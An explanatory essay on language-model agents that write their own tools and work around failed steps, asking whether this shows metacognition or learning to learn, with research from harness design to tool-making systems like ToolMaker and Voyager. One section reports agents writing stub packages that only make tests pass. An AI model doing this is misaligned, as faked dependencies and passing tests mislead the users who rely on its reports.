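# Language-model agents that write their own tools and get past obstacles: how much of it is metacognition

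## What agents do when they write a tool or get past an obstacle

A language-model agent is a program that carries out a task by repeatedly calling a large language model, a system trained to predict text. The model selects an action, receives the result and selects another until it stops. People use agents to repair software, set up other people's code and work through large numbers of documents, and the agents often do things nobody told them to do. An agent may write a small program and run it, once or many times; such code is a self-authored tool. An agent may also detect that a step has failed and find another way to reach the same goal without human help, which is self-unblocking. Both resemble metacognition, which is monitoring one's own thinking and using what one finds to decide what to do next. The resemblance could be misleading, and judging it requires some knowledge of how an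 agent's parts fit together.

### The loop, the harness and the context

A large language model (LLM) by itself only turns text into more text. Programmers make it an agent by wrapping it in software, called the harness, that supplies its instructions, tools, memory and stopping rules. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), therefore gives "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness" as its working definition.

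*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), written by an OpenAI employee, describes a full cycle in Codex, the company's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of available tools, some facts about the machine and the user's request. The model reads the prompt and either writes a message to the user, which ends the turn, or requests a tool call, such as the command that lists the files in a folder. The harness executes any requested call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. A single turn may include hundreds of calls. Because each new prompt begins with the entire old one, the model receives the history of the job at every step.

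All this text is called the context. In Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, the context holds the conversation so far, file contents, command output and standing instructions, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. Every model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and this limit is called the context window. As a long job nears the limit, the harness replaces the history with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. For example, the summary could omit a user's opening request to leave the original files alone before the agent reaches the step where it matters.

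Codex has a shell tool, which runs a command and returns its output. An agent can use one command to save code to a file and another to run it, so an agent with a shell needs no separate feature for making tools. Codex also has a tool for updating a plan of the task. The plan is added to the context as text, and nothing in the format guarantees that the agent will follow it.

*daVinci-Dev* (2026) studies *agentic mid-training*, the practice of exposing a model to records of such loops before its final training. It writes the choice of an action as aₜ ~ π_θ(a | hₜ₋₁, q), where q is the task, hₜ₋₁ is the record of all earlier actions and outputs, and π_θ is the model with its trained parameters θ. The parameters have no time index because they stay the same throughout the run. An agent keeps whatever it learns during the run as text in the record or as files on the machine. Its assessment of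 its own progress can affect later steps only if it is kept in one of these forms.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a user gives an agent a folder of 200 scanned reports and asks for every table as a spreadsheet. The scanner's software has already stored the words on each page, and their positions, in the files.

| The agent's action | Output that enters the context | Role in the example |
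|---|---|---|
| Runs a script that relies on a well-known table-extraction library | Error: no library of that name | The obstacle |
| Tries to install the library | Error: no network connection | The usual remedy fails |
| Lists the programs already on the machine | One of them prints each word on a page with its coordinates | Self-unblocking: the search for another route |
| Writes a parser that sorts words into rows by height and into columns by the gaps between them | Confirmation that the file exists | Making a tool |
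| Runs the parser on one report | A table with two columns run together | Test |
| Lets a narrower gap count as a column break and runs it again | A clean table | Repair |
| Runs the parser on all 200 reports | 200 spreadsheets, no errors | Using the tool at scale |
| Tells the user that the work is complete | None | Stopping |

Writing the tool and getting past the obstacle can both be explained without metacognition. "No network connection" is a fact about the machine, so an agent that reads it and tries something else is monitoring its surroundings. Self-monitoring would be needed where the output doesn't settle what to do next. After the failed installation, the agent could keep trying other download addresses for an hour unless something marks that approach as exhausted. Before writing the parser, it would need to judge whether it can write a good one or should ask the user to install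 the library. After extracting one clean table, it would need to judge how likely the parser is to work on the other 199 reports, some of which may have pages scanned sideways. At the end it has 200 spreadsheets and no error message, but the tables could still be wrong. In each case, monitoring would be the assessment (how sure am I, am I getting anywhere) and control would be the action that follows from it, such as testing ten more reports before the full run.

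*SW-A²-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for software agents, includes the log of an agent preparing the environment for AiZynthFinder, a program that plans chemical syntheses. The agent needed a library for handling Word documents. After three failed attempts with the standard installer, it switched to another installer, uv, which reported success but put the library in the wrong environment. The agent then wrote a file path by hand into the script, which fixed the first error but revealed that a second module was missing. It deleted its own patch, installed the missing module and specified the environment uv should use. The patch had fixed the first error and the new one had a different cause, so the deletion may show that the agent had assessed its own approach and found it poor. But the agent may also have been reproducing programmers' habit of tidying up, which is in the training data.

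When no error appears, agents do much worse. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 212 pairs of changes to open-source software in which the first change introduced a defect and a later one repaired it. They gave agents only the first task. Across eleven models, agents completed that task in 60.7% of cases on average, but did so without introducing the defect in only 14.8%. When told what the defect was, they reached 91.2%. The agents could nearly always deal with the defect once they knew about it, so the difficulty lay in noticing it. It is less clear how much of the gap is a failure of self-monitoring, because the human developers and reviewers had missed the same defects, which took a median of 88 days to surface. In one case, a change to Pytest, a testing program, broke for users of the package manager conda because conda does not create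 a marker file that the new code looked for. Foreseeing that failure requires knowledge of conda as much as doubt about one's own work.

Agents sometimes respond to a missing package by writing a replacement that doesn't do the package's job. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Matter (2026) built small code repositories that depended on packages the agents had no legitimate way to obtain. The agents first tried a normal installation. When it failed, they usually wrote a stub, a stand-in with the package's name that let the tests run without the original function. In one experiment, all 16 runs without a rule against this ended in fabrication. The sequence of missing library, failed installation, home-made replacement and passing test closely matches the table above. A reader told only that an agent "got past the obstacle" can't tell whether it wrote a working tool,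 like the invented agent's parser, which extracts tables, or a stub that does nothing.

### Metacognition in psychology

The psychologist John Flavell published an influential account of metacognition in 1979. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) restates it for language models as four interacting parts: goals, strategies for reaching them, metacognitive knowledge and metacognitive experiences. Metacognitive knowledge concerns one's own abilities, the demands of a task and the strategies that tend to work. Metacognitive experiences arise during the work, such as a feeling that the material is too hard to grasp at present. Such a feeling calls up relevant knowledge, which suggests a strategy, and the outcome brings a new feeling and may revise the knowledge. Oh and Gobet point out that Flavell's account has no working memory to carry these experiences from one cycle to the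 next, so it cannot explain how repeated failure leads a person to give up. An agent's context could serve as that memory, though a list of failed commands becomes an assessment only if something draws a conclusion from it.

Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, turned the idea into a mechanism with two levels. The object level does the thinking, in their case memorising and recalling. The meta-level holds a model of the object level, but not vice versa. Monitoring passes information up to the meta-level, and control passes information down to start, continue or end an action. For example, a student learning vocabulary sets a standard of mastery, judges after each attempt how well they have learned the word, and moves on when the judgement meets the standard.

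Monitoring and control can each occur without the other. A system that has only control issues orders but gets no feedback. Nelson and Narens call monitoring without control "spylike", as with a time traveller who may watch history but not change it. An agent that wrote "this installation is hopeless" and then tried it again would be monitoring without control.

Nelson and Narens's definition of metacognition does not require accuracy. In one of their experiments, students told to study each item until they were sure of perfect recall went on to recall 49%. The students misjudged badly, but they still used their judgements to decide when to stop. So an overconfident agent may be metacognitive in this sense, provided that its estimate affects what it does.

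The meta-level in an agent is hard to locate. It might be in the model, or show in the comments the model writes between actions, but some of the control is in the harness. Repo2Run, one of the systems that Matter tested, saves a snapshot before risky commands and restores it automatically when a command fails. This is a kind of recovery, but a programmer wrote the rule, and it would work the same way around a model that couldn't assess itself at all.

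In *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, a proposal for evaluating agents, Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) distinguish adaptive interaction from metacognitive monitoring. They class changing strategy after an error, rather than repeating the same call, as adaptive interaction, which they tie to planning. Metacognitive monitoring requires a layer above the loop that tracks the system's own reasoning, estimates the gaps in its knowledge and uses the estimate to regulate the whole run. They think current agent designs usually lack that layer. By their definitions, the agent in the invented example, which writes its own parser after an installation fails, has so far shown only adaptive interaction.

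### Why researchers dispute the label

Work on language models rarely keeps to such distinctions. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), finds no clear or agreed definition of the term. Many papers use it for simple reflection, in which a model reads its output and revises it. Others use it for a model's ability to judge its competence from its internal states, its belief that it knows a given claim, or its capacity to keep up performance by changing strategy as the task changes. Studies of confidence test whether a model that reports 80% certainty is right about 80% of the time. A model could have one of these capacities without the others. A well-calibrated model could ignore its doubts when it acts, and an agent that readily changes strategy could be useless at predicting its errors. Liu and colleagues use the term broadly and conclude that language models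 are "not yet capable of robust metacognition", though they list signs of a weaker kind. They add that a system could perform the functions of metacognition without being conscious, so the dispute over consciousness can be set aside.

Agents' logs are full of written reflections such as "wait, that failed, let me reconsider", but these may not show that an agent is monitoring its own work. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined such reflections in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, as they solved mathematics problems. Over 90% of the reflections that followed a candidate answer merely confirmed it. That figure includes both confirmations of right answers, which a good checker would also make, and repetitions of wrong ones. Stronger evidence against useful monitoring is that the models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, when it should produce the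 reverse. Nelson and Narens advised treating people's introspective reports as data to be explained, without assuming that they describe the underlying process, and the same advice applies to agents' reflections.

The rival explanation is that agents imitate their training data, which now includes sequences that look like self-correction. The corpus behind *daVinci-Dev* includes 68.6 billion tokens (word fragments) of workflows rebuilt from millions of pull requests, the sets of changes that programmers submit to a shared project. Each sample contains the relevant files and then the edits in order, with commentary from another language model in between. Another 3.1 billion tokens come from agents working in real environments, and include actual test failures and the revisions that followed. This training data therefore contains many examples of programmers and agents hitting an error and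 trying something else.

Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025), in *PALADIN*, trained models to recover from tool failures. They inserted faults such as timeouts into records of tool use, cut each record at the fault and had GPT-5 write a continuation that fixed the problem. They trained on more than 50,000 of these records, giving extra weight to the words after a "Recovery:" tag. During use, the system also looked up the most similar of some 55 stored failures and applied the matching remedy. Gemma 3 12B's recovery rate rose from 23.75% to 89.68%, or to about 61% without the lookup. The tools were simulated and GPT-5 did the grading, so the exact figures may not transfer to live systems. The resulting behaviour fits the description of self-unblocking, though no part of the procedure has the model estimate its own ability.

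An agent that learned by imitation may still be monitoring itself, since people also learn to check their work by watching others do it. Behavior that comes from habit should depend only on the error message, while self-monitoring should also depend on the agent's own state. Suppose an agent gets the same missing-library error on two folders of reports, one with plain tables that it can parse and one with tables that it can't. If it writes a parser for both with equal confidence, habit is enough to explain what it does. If it consults the user before attempting the harder folder, an estimate of its own ability becomes a plausible explanation, though it might only have learned which tables are hard.

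Three questions therefore need evidence. The first is whether writing tools and getting past obstacles helps at all. A parser takes time to write and test, and for three reports it might have been quicker to copy the tables out directly, so the useful comparison is between the same agent with and without tools it wrote itself. The second is whether the behaviour depends on self-monitoring, which a log of errors and detours cannot establish by itself. The third is whether the behaviour carries over to new tasks. An agent that has parsed 200 reports might handle the next unfamiliar format better, or even get better at learning such formats, or it might do no better than before.

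## How solving a task differs from learning to learn

An agent that has parsed 200 scanned reports may do better on the next folder for several different reasons. It may improvise well again. It may have kept its parser, or its developers may have trained the model further since. It may also have become better at working out unfamiliar formats. People who describe agents as "self-improving" often don't distinguish between these explanations, although only the last is learning to learn.

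### Four kinds of change

Improvising happens within one task. In the invented example, the agent saw that two columns had run together and changed its parser to treat a narrower gap as a column break. Unless someone saves the parser, a new run starts without that correction. Researchers call this kind of adjustment in-context learning because it changes only the context, not the model's weights.

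An agent can save something for later runs, such as the parser itself or a note that the scanner's software stores word positions. In *Adaptation of Agentic AI*, Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025) class most such memories and skill libraries as changes to the agent's tools, because they change while the model stays frozen.

Training changes the model's weights. For example, a developer could train the next version of the model on logs of successful parsing runs. The difference between training and improvising matters most when something goes wrong. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that an operator can delete a harmful document from a memory store, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. Training and improvising are also becoming harder to tell apart. The method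 in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) updates weights while the model is in use, so they act as a long-term memory of what it has read.

An agent that improves how it learns can keep the improvement in any of these stores. Suppose it finds, after working on several formats, that looking at the five oddest pages before writing any code exposes most of the problems, and it now starts every new format that way. The habit could be in a note or in the weights. It counts as learning to learn if the agent needs fewer attempts to master the next unfamiliar format, which we can tell only from its scores.

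### A measurable criterion

Let P(n, k) be the agent's score on its k-th attempt at the n-th new kind of task. In the running example, a kind of task is a document format, each attempt uses a fresh batch of reports, and the score is the percentage of tables that are correct. After each attempt, the agent sees which tables were wrong.

Let P(n, k) be an agent's score on its kth attempt at the nth format. An agent is competent at a format if it scores well on the first attempt, meaning P(n, 1) is high. It learns if its score rises over repeated attempts at the same format. It learns to learn if that rise becomes steeper as it works through more formats. With five attempts per format, the rise is L(n) = P(n, 5) − P(n, 1), and the test is whether L(n) increases from early formats to late ones.

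| Invented agent | First format, attempts 1 and 5 | L(1) | Tenth format, attempts 1 and 5 | L(10) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85, 85 | 0 | 85, 85 | 0 | Competent, does not learn |
| B | 40, 60 | 20 | 40, 60 | 20 | Learns, but no faster than before |
| C | 40, 50 | 10 | 40, 80 | 40 | Learns to learn |

Agent C is the only one that learns to learn, but agent A does better on every attempt in the table, so A is the better choice for a customer with one folder of reports.

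A library can make agent B look like agent C. Suppose B has saved a parser for each of nine formats, and the tenth task uses one of those formats. B scores 90 on both its first and fifth attempts, so L(10) is zero. Someone who plots only first attempts will see a climb from 40 to 90 and may report that B has learned to learn, when it only looked up the answer. The error is harder to catch if B writes a new parser first and opens the library only when that fails. Its scores are then 40, 90, 90, 90, 90, which gives an L(10) of 50, higher than agent C's.

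An experimenter can rule this out by choosing later formats that no stored tool solves, or by clearing the stored solutions before each new format and leaving only the agent's notes on method. The formats must also be equally hard on average, and each attempt should get the same amount of computation. *Is This LLM Library Learning?* (2026) shows that the apparent benefits of library-learning systems often vanish or reverse once the comparison accounts for computation. It also finds no evidence that LEGO-Prover, a system meant to learn reusable lemmas for mathematical proofs, directly reuses the lemmas it stores, so a growing library doesn't establish that an agent uses what it saved.

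### The case for agents that direct their own learning

Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, use the two-level picture from psychology with learning itself at the lower level. In their example, an athlete taking up a new sport knows that their endurance is good and their agility poor, plans drills accordingly, tracks how many passes succeed, and gets a coach when practising alone stops helping. This leads to their first premise, that sustained self-improvement needs metacognitive knowledge, planning (what to learn, and how) and evaluation (whether the learner is progressing, and whether the way of learning works).

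Their next premise is that human designers still do much of this for today's agents. STaR, a 2022 system, has a model attempt reasoning problems, trains it on the solutions that reached the right answer, and repeats. People chose the problems, the training method and the measure of success. Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, controls more of its learning because it picks its own next task and keeps track of its skills, but the way it acquires skills never changes. Liu and van der Schaar found few systems, if any, that revise how they learn.

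The argument also depends on fixed procedures failing, which they say can happen in two situations. When the domain changes, a loop like STaR's, which relies on known right answers, may be no use for something like fine motor control. When the agent improves, a procedure that suited a weaker agent may stop working, for instance because the agent's ability to produce solutions has outgrown its ability to check them. They conclude that lasting, general self-improvement requires "intrinsic" metacognition, in which the agent does the assessing and planning itself. Metacognition can be intrinsic even if a human wrote the instruction to reflect, as long as the agent makes the decisions that shape its learning while it is going on.

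Self-unblocking does not meet this standard. Liu and van der Schaar classify Reflexion, in which an agent comments on its failed attempt and tries again, as working at the level of the task. An agent that switches installers after an error does much the same. It would meet the standard if, for example, it noticed that studying the scanner's file format had taught it more than trial and error had, and changed how it worked on later jobs.

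The premise about human designers has good support. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) agree in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that deployed models learn "essentially nothing" and that engineers act as the controller, selecting the data and deciding when to switch between modes of learning. The claim that fixed procedures must fail has less support. STaR's loop would break down outside its domain, but that doesn't show that every fixed loop would.

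Dupoux and colleagues propose a learner whose top controller is hardwired. An evolution-like search would set the controller's rules in advance, including when to explore, plan or act, and everything below it would learn. The controller would be fixed but still part of the agent, so being fixed and being external are separate properties, though Liu and van der Schaar treat them as one fault. Something must stay fixed anyway, because an agent that revises its learning methods needs some method for revising them.

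Human learning offers some support for a controller that learns. According to *Metacognitive Skill Learning* (2026), a dissertation in cognitive science, people discover which metacognitive strategies suit a context and make them automatic through practice, and artificial systems should be able to do the same. Dupoux and colleagues accept that people pick up learning strategies at school, but argue that a fixed controller could allow for this by directing the learner's attention to teachers. Liu and van der Schaar think many of the ingredients of intrinsic metacognition already exist, but treat its advantage as a hypothesis that needs systematic study. They favour sharing control with people because an agent left entirely to itself could get trapped in unproductive loops.

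### Training as the outer loop

On the opposing view, much of the learning to learn happens before anyone uses the agent. The idea comes from meta-learning, a field that studies how to produce a learning algorithm by learning. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) defines the inner loop of meta-learning as an algorithm f that adapts to a new task, and the outer loop as the process that learns f.

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, trace the idea back to work by Thrun and Pratt in 1998. In 2016 two groups, led by Duan and Wang, trained neural networks with memory on many tasks by reinforcement learning, which strengthens actions that lead to reward. The finished network could adapt to a new task through its memory alone, with no change to its weights. Finn's group took another route in 2017 and used the outer loop to find starting weights from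 which a little further training would suffice. *When Context Sticks* (2026) credits the 2020 paper on GPT-3, an early large language model, with applying the scheme to such models. Training on a broad range of text is the outer loop, and adapting to the examples in a prompt is the inner one. (The labels vary: the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* assigns them the other way round, and calls the arrangement "static" metalearning because the examples in a prompt never alter the weights.)

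Ordinary training produces the ability to learn how to learn as a by-product, but Jiang, Jiang and colleagues trained for it directly. Their system, LaMer, gives a model up to three attempts at the same puzzle. Standard reinforcement learning credits an action only with the reward from its own attempt. LaMer credits actions in the first attempt with G = g₁ + γg₂ + γ²g₃, where g₁, g₂ and g₃ are the rewards from the three attempts and γ, usually 0.6, gives later attempts less weight. An exploratory action that makes the first attempt fail but helps the second succeed can therefore still earn credit. Between attempts the model writes a reflection on what went wrong, and LaMer uses the reward from the next attempt to train the model to write better reflections.

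On Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes into place, LaMer solved 42.4% of puzzles at the first attempt and 55.9% within three. The best conventionally trained version of the same model solved 41.6% at the first attempt and 44.1% within three. These figures count success within k attempts, which can never fall as k rises, so they are not P(n, k). They imply that when LaMer retried puzzles it had just failed, it solved about 17% of them, against about 3% for the conventionally trained version. On Minesweeper, LaMer did worse at the first attempt (44.1% against 52.0%) but much better within three (74.4% against 55.1%), as one would expect of an agent that spends its first game exploring.

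The reflections also mattered. On Sokoban, a version of LaMer with only the record of its past attempts reached 34.8%, while one with only its reflections reached 56.4%. *First Try Matters* found that most reflections on mathematics problems only confirmed the answer. LaMer's reflections earned a reward only if they helped with the next attempt, which may be why they were more useful.

LaMer is good evidence that an outer loop can make success rise more steeply with k, at least for a small 4-billion-parameter model on games like those it trained on. The evidence on new kinds of task is weaker. After training on four types of simulated household chore, LaMer completed 81.0% of tasks of an unseen type, cooling an object and putting it away, compared with 58.1% for conventional training. But this result is a single success rate, not a curve over attempts, so it could reflect greater competence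 as easily as faster learning. *MAGE* (2026) extends the approach to games against opponents, again explicitly training a model to learn over a sequence of episodes.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out the broader view in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). He places training between human evolution and human learning, which would explain why it needs trillions of words when a person needs far fewer. In-context learning then resembles learning on the job, "but a little weaker and a little short term". An early model given a list of house sizes and prices could continue the pattern, in effect performing a rough linear regression, though it had never seen that list. Amodei says developers likewise train agents on many tasks to get general ability, without trying to cover every skill. A context of a million tokens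 holds days or weeks of human reading, and he regards longer contexts as an engineering problem. Patel objected that his video editors get better over months as they absorb his tastes, and that coding agents are a special case because the codebase serves as their memory.

The strongest reply is Steven Byrnes's *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026). Byrnes imagines training a model by imitation to predict the moves of a second program as that program teaches itself a video game over a million rounds of practice. The second program improves by changing its weights throughout. The imitator's weights are frozen after training, so it would have to reproduce the effect of those changes using only its temporary internal activity. Byrnes grants that in-context learning can mimic a few such updates, but thinks it cannot mimic millions. On this account, a longer context gives a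 model more information but no new ways to think. Byrnes predicts that if a model's context contained a textbook on a new science unlike anything in its training data, the model could not understand, criticise and extend the field.

That prediction is a judgement with no experiment behind it, and the argument concerns imitation, whereas LaMer learned from reward. But LaMer's weights are also frozen in use, so the worry about capacity applies to it as well. Much of the disagreement is about how far P(n, k) can keep rising. Amodei's argument requires the rise to last for weeks' worth of material, which would cover a great deal of paid work, while Byrnes has in mind the twenty years it takes a teenager to become a leading expert. Some proposals fall between these. McDermott, Heath and Parhi (2026) want to extend in-context learning over an agent's whole lifetime, but because the computation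 standard models need grows with the square of the text's length, they would have part of the model learn during use, which brings back something close to changing weights.

### Recall, and how to tell the readings apart

A simpler explanation is that the agent only recalls common programming practice from its training data, without self-direction or a trained ability to learn. This would explain a high P(n, 1) on familiar work, and even some rise as k increases, since each new error message can prompt the agent to recall another standard fix.

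The nearest general discussion is *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2026). De Wynter notes that models rely on prior knowledge and the examples they receive, without explicitly encoding what they observe, but argues that in-context learning is still learning in the mathematical sense and that only experiments can establish what kind. Relying on prior knowledge doesn't settle whether a model is learning, because people also rely on it whenever they learn.

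A better test would use formats whose rules no programmer has seen. The columns might swap places on every page whose number is prime, or the labels might be meaningless. The experimenter would give the agent several attempts at each of thirty such formats, keeping its weights frozen. Between formats, the experimenter would clear the agent's stored solutions but leave its notes on how it had worked.

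If the agent relies on recall, it should do well on ordinary formats and badly on these, with little improvement over the attempts, because no standard fix works on them. If training has taught it to learn from context, its scores should rise with k even here, but L(n) should be about the same for the thirtieth format as for the first, or grow only as far as its notes can substitute for further training. If it directs its own learning, L(n) should keep growing, but grow less when the experimenter replaces the agent's choices about what to try and how to study with a fixed schedule. The comparison with a fixed schedule is needed because an agent could also get faster by following a good procedure that someone else wrote. Tests of the skills that agents write for themselves come closest to this comparison, provided they measure the rise over repeated attempts as well as the first score.

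## Systems built to make their own tools

Since 2023, researchers have built several systems mainly to have a language model write tools. These systems are good evidence that models can write working tools, even for demanding scientific software. They are weaker evidence that a model can tell when it needs a tool, because in most of them the designer made that decision. If the user in the invented example had told the agent to write a parser, the same code would show that the agent can program, but not that it had judged a parser worth writing.

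### The designs of 2023

In *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023) had an expensive model make tools for a cheaper one to use. GPT-4 wrote a Python function from three solved examples of a task, then wrote tests from three more. The tests also served as demonstrations of how to turn a question in words into a call to the function. GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose calls cost less than a fifteenth as much, used the function and demonstrations to answer 240 new questions.

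The arrangement saves money if the task recurs. Let C be the cost of a call to the expensive model, c the cost of a call to the cheap one, and m the number of expensive calls spent on making the tool. Answering n questions with the tool costs mC + nc, compared with nC for the expensive model alone. If C = 15c, the tool saves money once n exceeds 15m/14, which is slightly more than m.

The cheap model also became much more accurate. On puzzles about five objects that change hands several times, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 61.6% when it wrote out its reasoning and 99.6% with GPT-4's function. On scheduling meetings, it scored 18.9% without written reasoning and 100% with the function. On completing sequences of brackets, GPT-4 scored lower with its own function than GPT-3.5 Turbo did (87.5% against 92.2%), because it sometimes closed a few brackets itself before passing the text to the function.

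In these tests the designers decided that each task would have a tool. Cai and colleagues also tried a version with a "dispatcher", a model that reads each incoming request and either picks a stored tool or signals that a new one is needed. It made the right choice about 96% of the time when some requests came from tasks without a tool. But the tasks were as different as sorting words and scheduling meetings, and the dispatcher only had to recognize whether a request resembled a task with a stored tool, not judge whether the model could manage without one.

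In *CREATOR*, Qian, Han and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write a tool for every problem. The model first writes a general function, such as a solver for three simultaneous equations, and then writes the code that applies it to the numbers in the question. The harness runs both, and if there is an error, the model gets the message and tries again. The instructions require a tool each time, so the model doesn't decide whether the problem needs one.

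In CREATOR's tests on competition mathematics, ChatGPT solved 49.8% of problems by writing an ordinary program and 53.9% when it could also repair the program after an error. Asking it to write a general function and apply it in one go raised this to 57.2%, and separating the two steps raised it to 59.7%. Repair, which needs no reusable tool, therefore accounts for about four of the ten points gained.

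The model had more to decide in *Voyager*, a Minecraft agent that picks its own next task. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) told GPT-4 what the agent had, what was around it, and which tasks it had completed or failed, then asked for a next task that was not too hard. GPT-4 wrote a program to carry out the task, read the resulting errors and game messages (for example, that it needed two more planks) and revised the code. A second copy of GPT-4 judged whether the task was done. If it was, the harness stored the program under a description of what it did, and later retrieved the five most relevant programs for each new task. After four failed rounds, the agent moved on to another task.

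Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds, 3.3 times as many as the agents it was compared with. The number of items fell by 93% when tasks were assigned in random order instead of chosen by GPT-4, and by 73% without the second copy's checks. These assessments affected what the agent did next, as Nelson and Narens's account of monitoring and control requires. But the designers had built every assessment into the system, and some were wrong. GPT-4 proposed making a copper sword, which did not exist in the game, and the checker once failed to recognise spider string as a sign that the agent had beaten a spider.

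The harness stored every program that passed the check, so GPT-4 also never decided whether a program was worth keeping. In a new world, Voyager completed four unfamiliar tasks in an average of 18 to 21 rounds with its library and 26 to 36 without it. This is weak evidence that keeping tools helps, because there were only three runs of each.

Storing every tool makes the right one harder to find as a library grows. *ToolLibGen* (2025) gives the example of two functions both called "get_root", one for quadratic equations and the other for trigonometric ones, so a search can easily return the wrong one. It proposes a pipeline that sorts tools by topic, then uses one model to merge related tools into a few general ones and another to check that nothing is lost. This improved accuracy by over 3% on questions that had not been used to make the tools. Here too, the designers decided when the models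 would tidy the library.

### Testing and repairing a tool

The early tool makers were poor at fixing their mistakes. Cai and colleagues found that error messages led to a successful correction in only 2 of 60 trials. Two later systems are built around repair, and they differ mainly in who judges whether a tool works.

Wölflein, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Making Agent Tools*, present ToolMaker, which turns the code published with a scientific paper into a function that an agent can call. Such code is often hard to install and comes with little guidance. The user supplies a short description of the task, the address of the code and a list of inputs with an example of each. ToolMaker, running on GPT-4o, then works through these steps:

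1. An agent installs the code and everything it depends on inside an isolated environment, and the harness saves a snapshot of the result.
2. The agent reads the code and plans the tool, and the model writes a first version.
3. The harness restores the snapshot and runs the tool on the user's example.
4. The model judges whether the output is plausible and free of errors. If it is, the tool is finished.
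5. If not, the agent looks for the cause, and the model rewrites the tool and summarises the attempt. The harness then returns to step 3, with the summary in the context.

One task was to train a classifier that predicts a biological marker from microscope images of tissue. The published software can train one only after a separate step has reduced the images to numerical features. ToolMaker worked this out from its failures and, after nine rounds of repair, produced a tool that performed both steps, at a cost of $2.27.

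Wölflein and colleagues tested ToolMaker on 15 tasks, mostly medical, using inputs it had not seen while making the tools. They compared it with OpenHands, a general coding agent that used the same model and much the same instructions.

| | ToolMaker | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a fully correct tool | 12 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Unit tests passed | 116 of 124 | 31 of 124 |
| Average actions per tool | 21.8 | 7.5 |
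| Average cost per tool | $0.94 | $0.15 |

OpenHands failed on seven tasks because its installation script crashed. Its tools cost so little to make that it still spent less per correct tool (about $0.74, against $1.18 for ToolMaker), but it succeeded only on some of the easiest tasks. OpenHands also took a third as many actions, so some of ToolMaker's advantage may come from a harness that makes the model keep going. Wölflein and colleagues chose only software that they could install themselves, so they never tested ToolMaker on a repository that nobody could get to work.

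The user decided that there should be a tool and what it should do, and the designers fixed the order of the steps. The model chose the commands, diagnosed the failures and judged the output. Judging the output is the part closest to self-monitoring, and it wasn't fully reliable. As published, the loop ends only when the model accepts a result, so it presumably accepted the three faulty tools. One of them analysed protein sequences and failed when a sequence contained a masked position. The user's example had no masked position, and the model didn't try the tool on a different input. When Wölflein and colleagues put a masked position in the example and ran ToolMaker again, the new tool passed every test.

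A system at Amazon tests each tool against cases with known answers instead of relying on the model's judgement. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that handles alarms at the dock of a fulfilment centre, a warehouse that ships packages. The agent follows a written procedure with 44 decision points, such as whether a measurement has crossed an alert threshold. Originally, a model wrote new code for each decision point it reached, typically over 10 to 20 turns, even though the procedure and data sources stayed the same from one alarm to the next.

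The new system writes a tool for each decision point before any alarm arrives. An agent first works through three sample cases using the real data systems, which reveals details missing from the procedure, such as data field names. A model then writes the tool from the procedure and the record of the agent's work. The harness runs the tool on at least 100 labelled cases, and the models get up to three rounds to diagnose and fix its mistakes.

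A tool passed the test only if it was right on every one of 100 to 200 new cases. Of the tools built from the written procedure alone, 75.7% passed. Adding the record of real cases raised the pass rate to 84.9%, adding the repair loop instead raised it to 89.3%, and adding both raised it to 94.5%. Most of the remaining failures came from gaps in the procedure or the labelled cases. When Kujanpää and colleagues filled those gaps in a separate trial with Claude Opus 4.6, the pass rate reached 99.9%.

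In production, the tools reduced the agent's median time per alarm by 42%. On 1,500 historical alarms, they reduced the error rate from 2.8% to 1.8% with one model running the agent and from 1.7% to 0.8% with another. Kujanpää and colleagues emphasise the second result, a 53% reduction, which amounts to about 14 fewer mistakes in 1,500 alarms. That may still matter a lot where a wrong diagnosis can shut down equipment.

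Much of the improvement came from having the agent improvise less. When it wrote new code each time, it sometimes used a similar but wrong measurement, or reached the right conclusion and then reported it incorrectly. A fixed tool gives the same answer to the same input, which also makes faults elsewhere easier to find. In one case, a data field had a different type in the live system than in the test system. The agent's newly written code had worked around the difference, so alarms were still handled but a fault that needed fixing stayed hidden. The tool failed the same way every time, which led the engineers to the cause.

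People made nearly all the decisions about which tools should exist. The procedure determined the list of tools, experts specified the logic behind the labelled answers, and approving new versions for use is among the tasks that "remain human decisions". The agent decides to write its own code when a tool is missing or fails, but only because its designers built in that fallback. The system therefore shows that models can build and maintain reliable tools when people supply a clear specification and a way to test the result.

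### Training one model to write and use tools

The systems described so far used models with no special training in writing tools. In *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026) introduce SMITH, a method that uses reinforcement learning to train a single model both to write tools and to use them. They reason that a model that has to use its own tools will learn to write ones that are easy to use.

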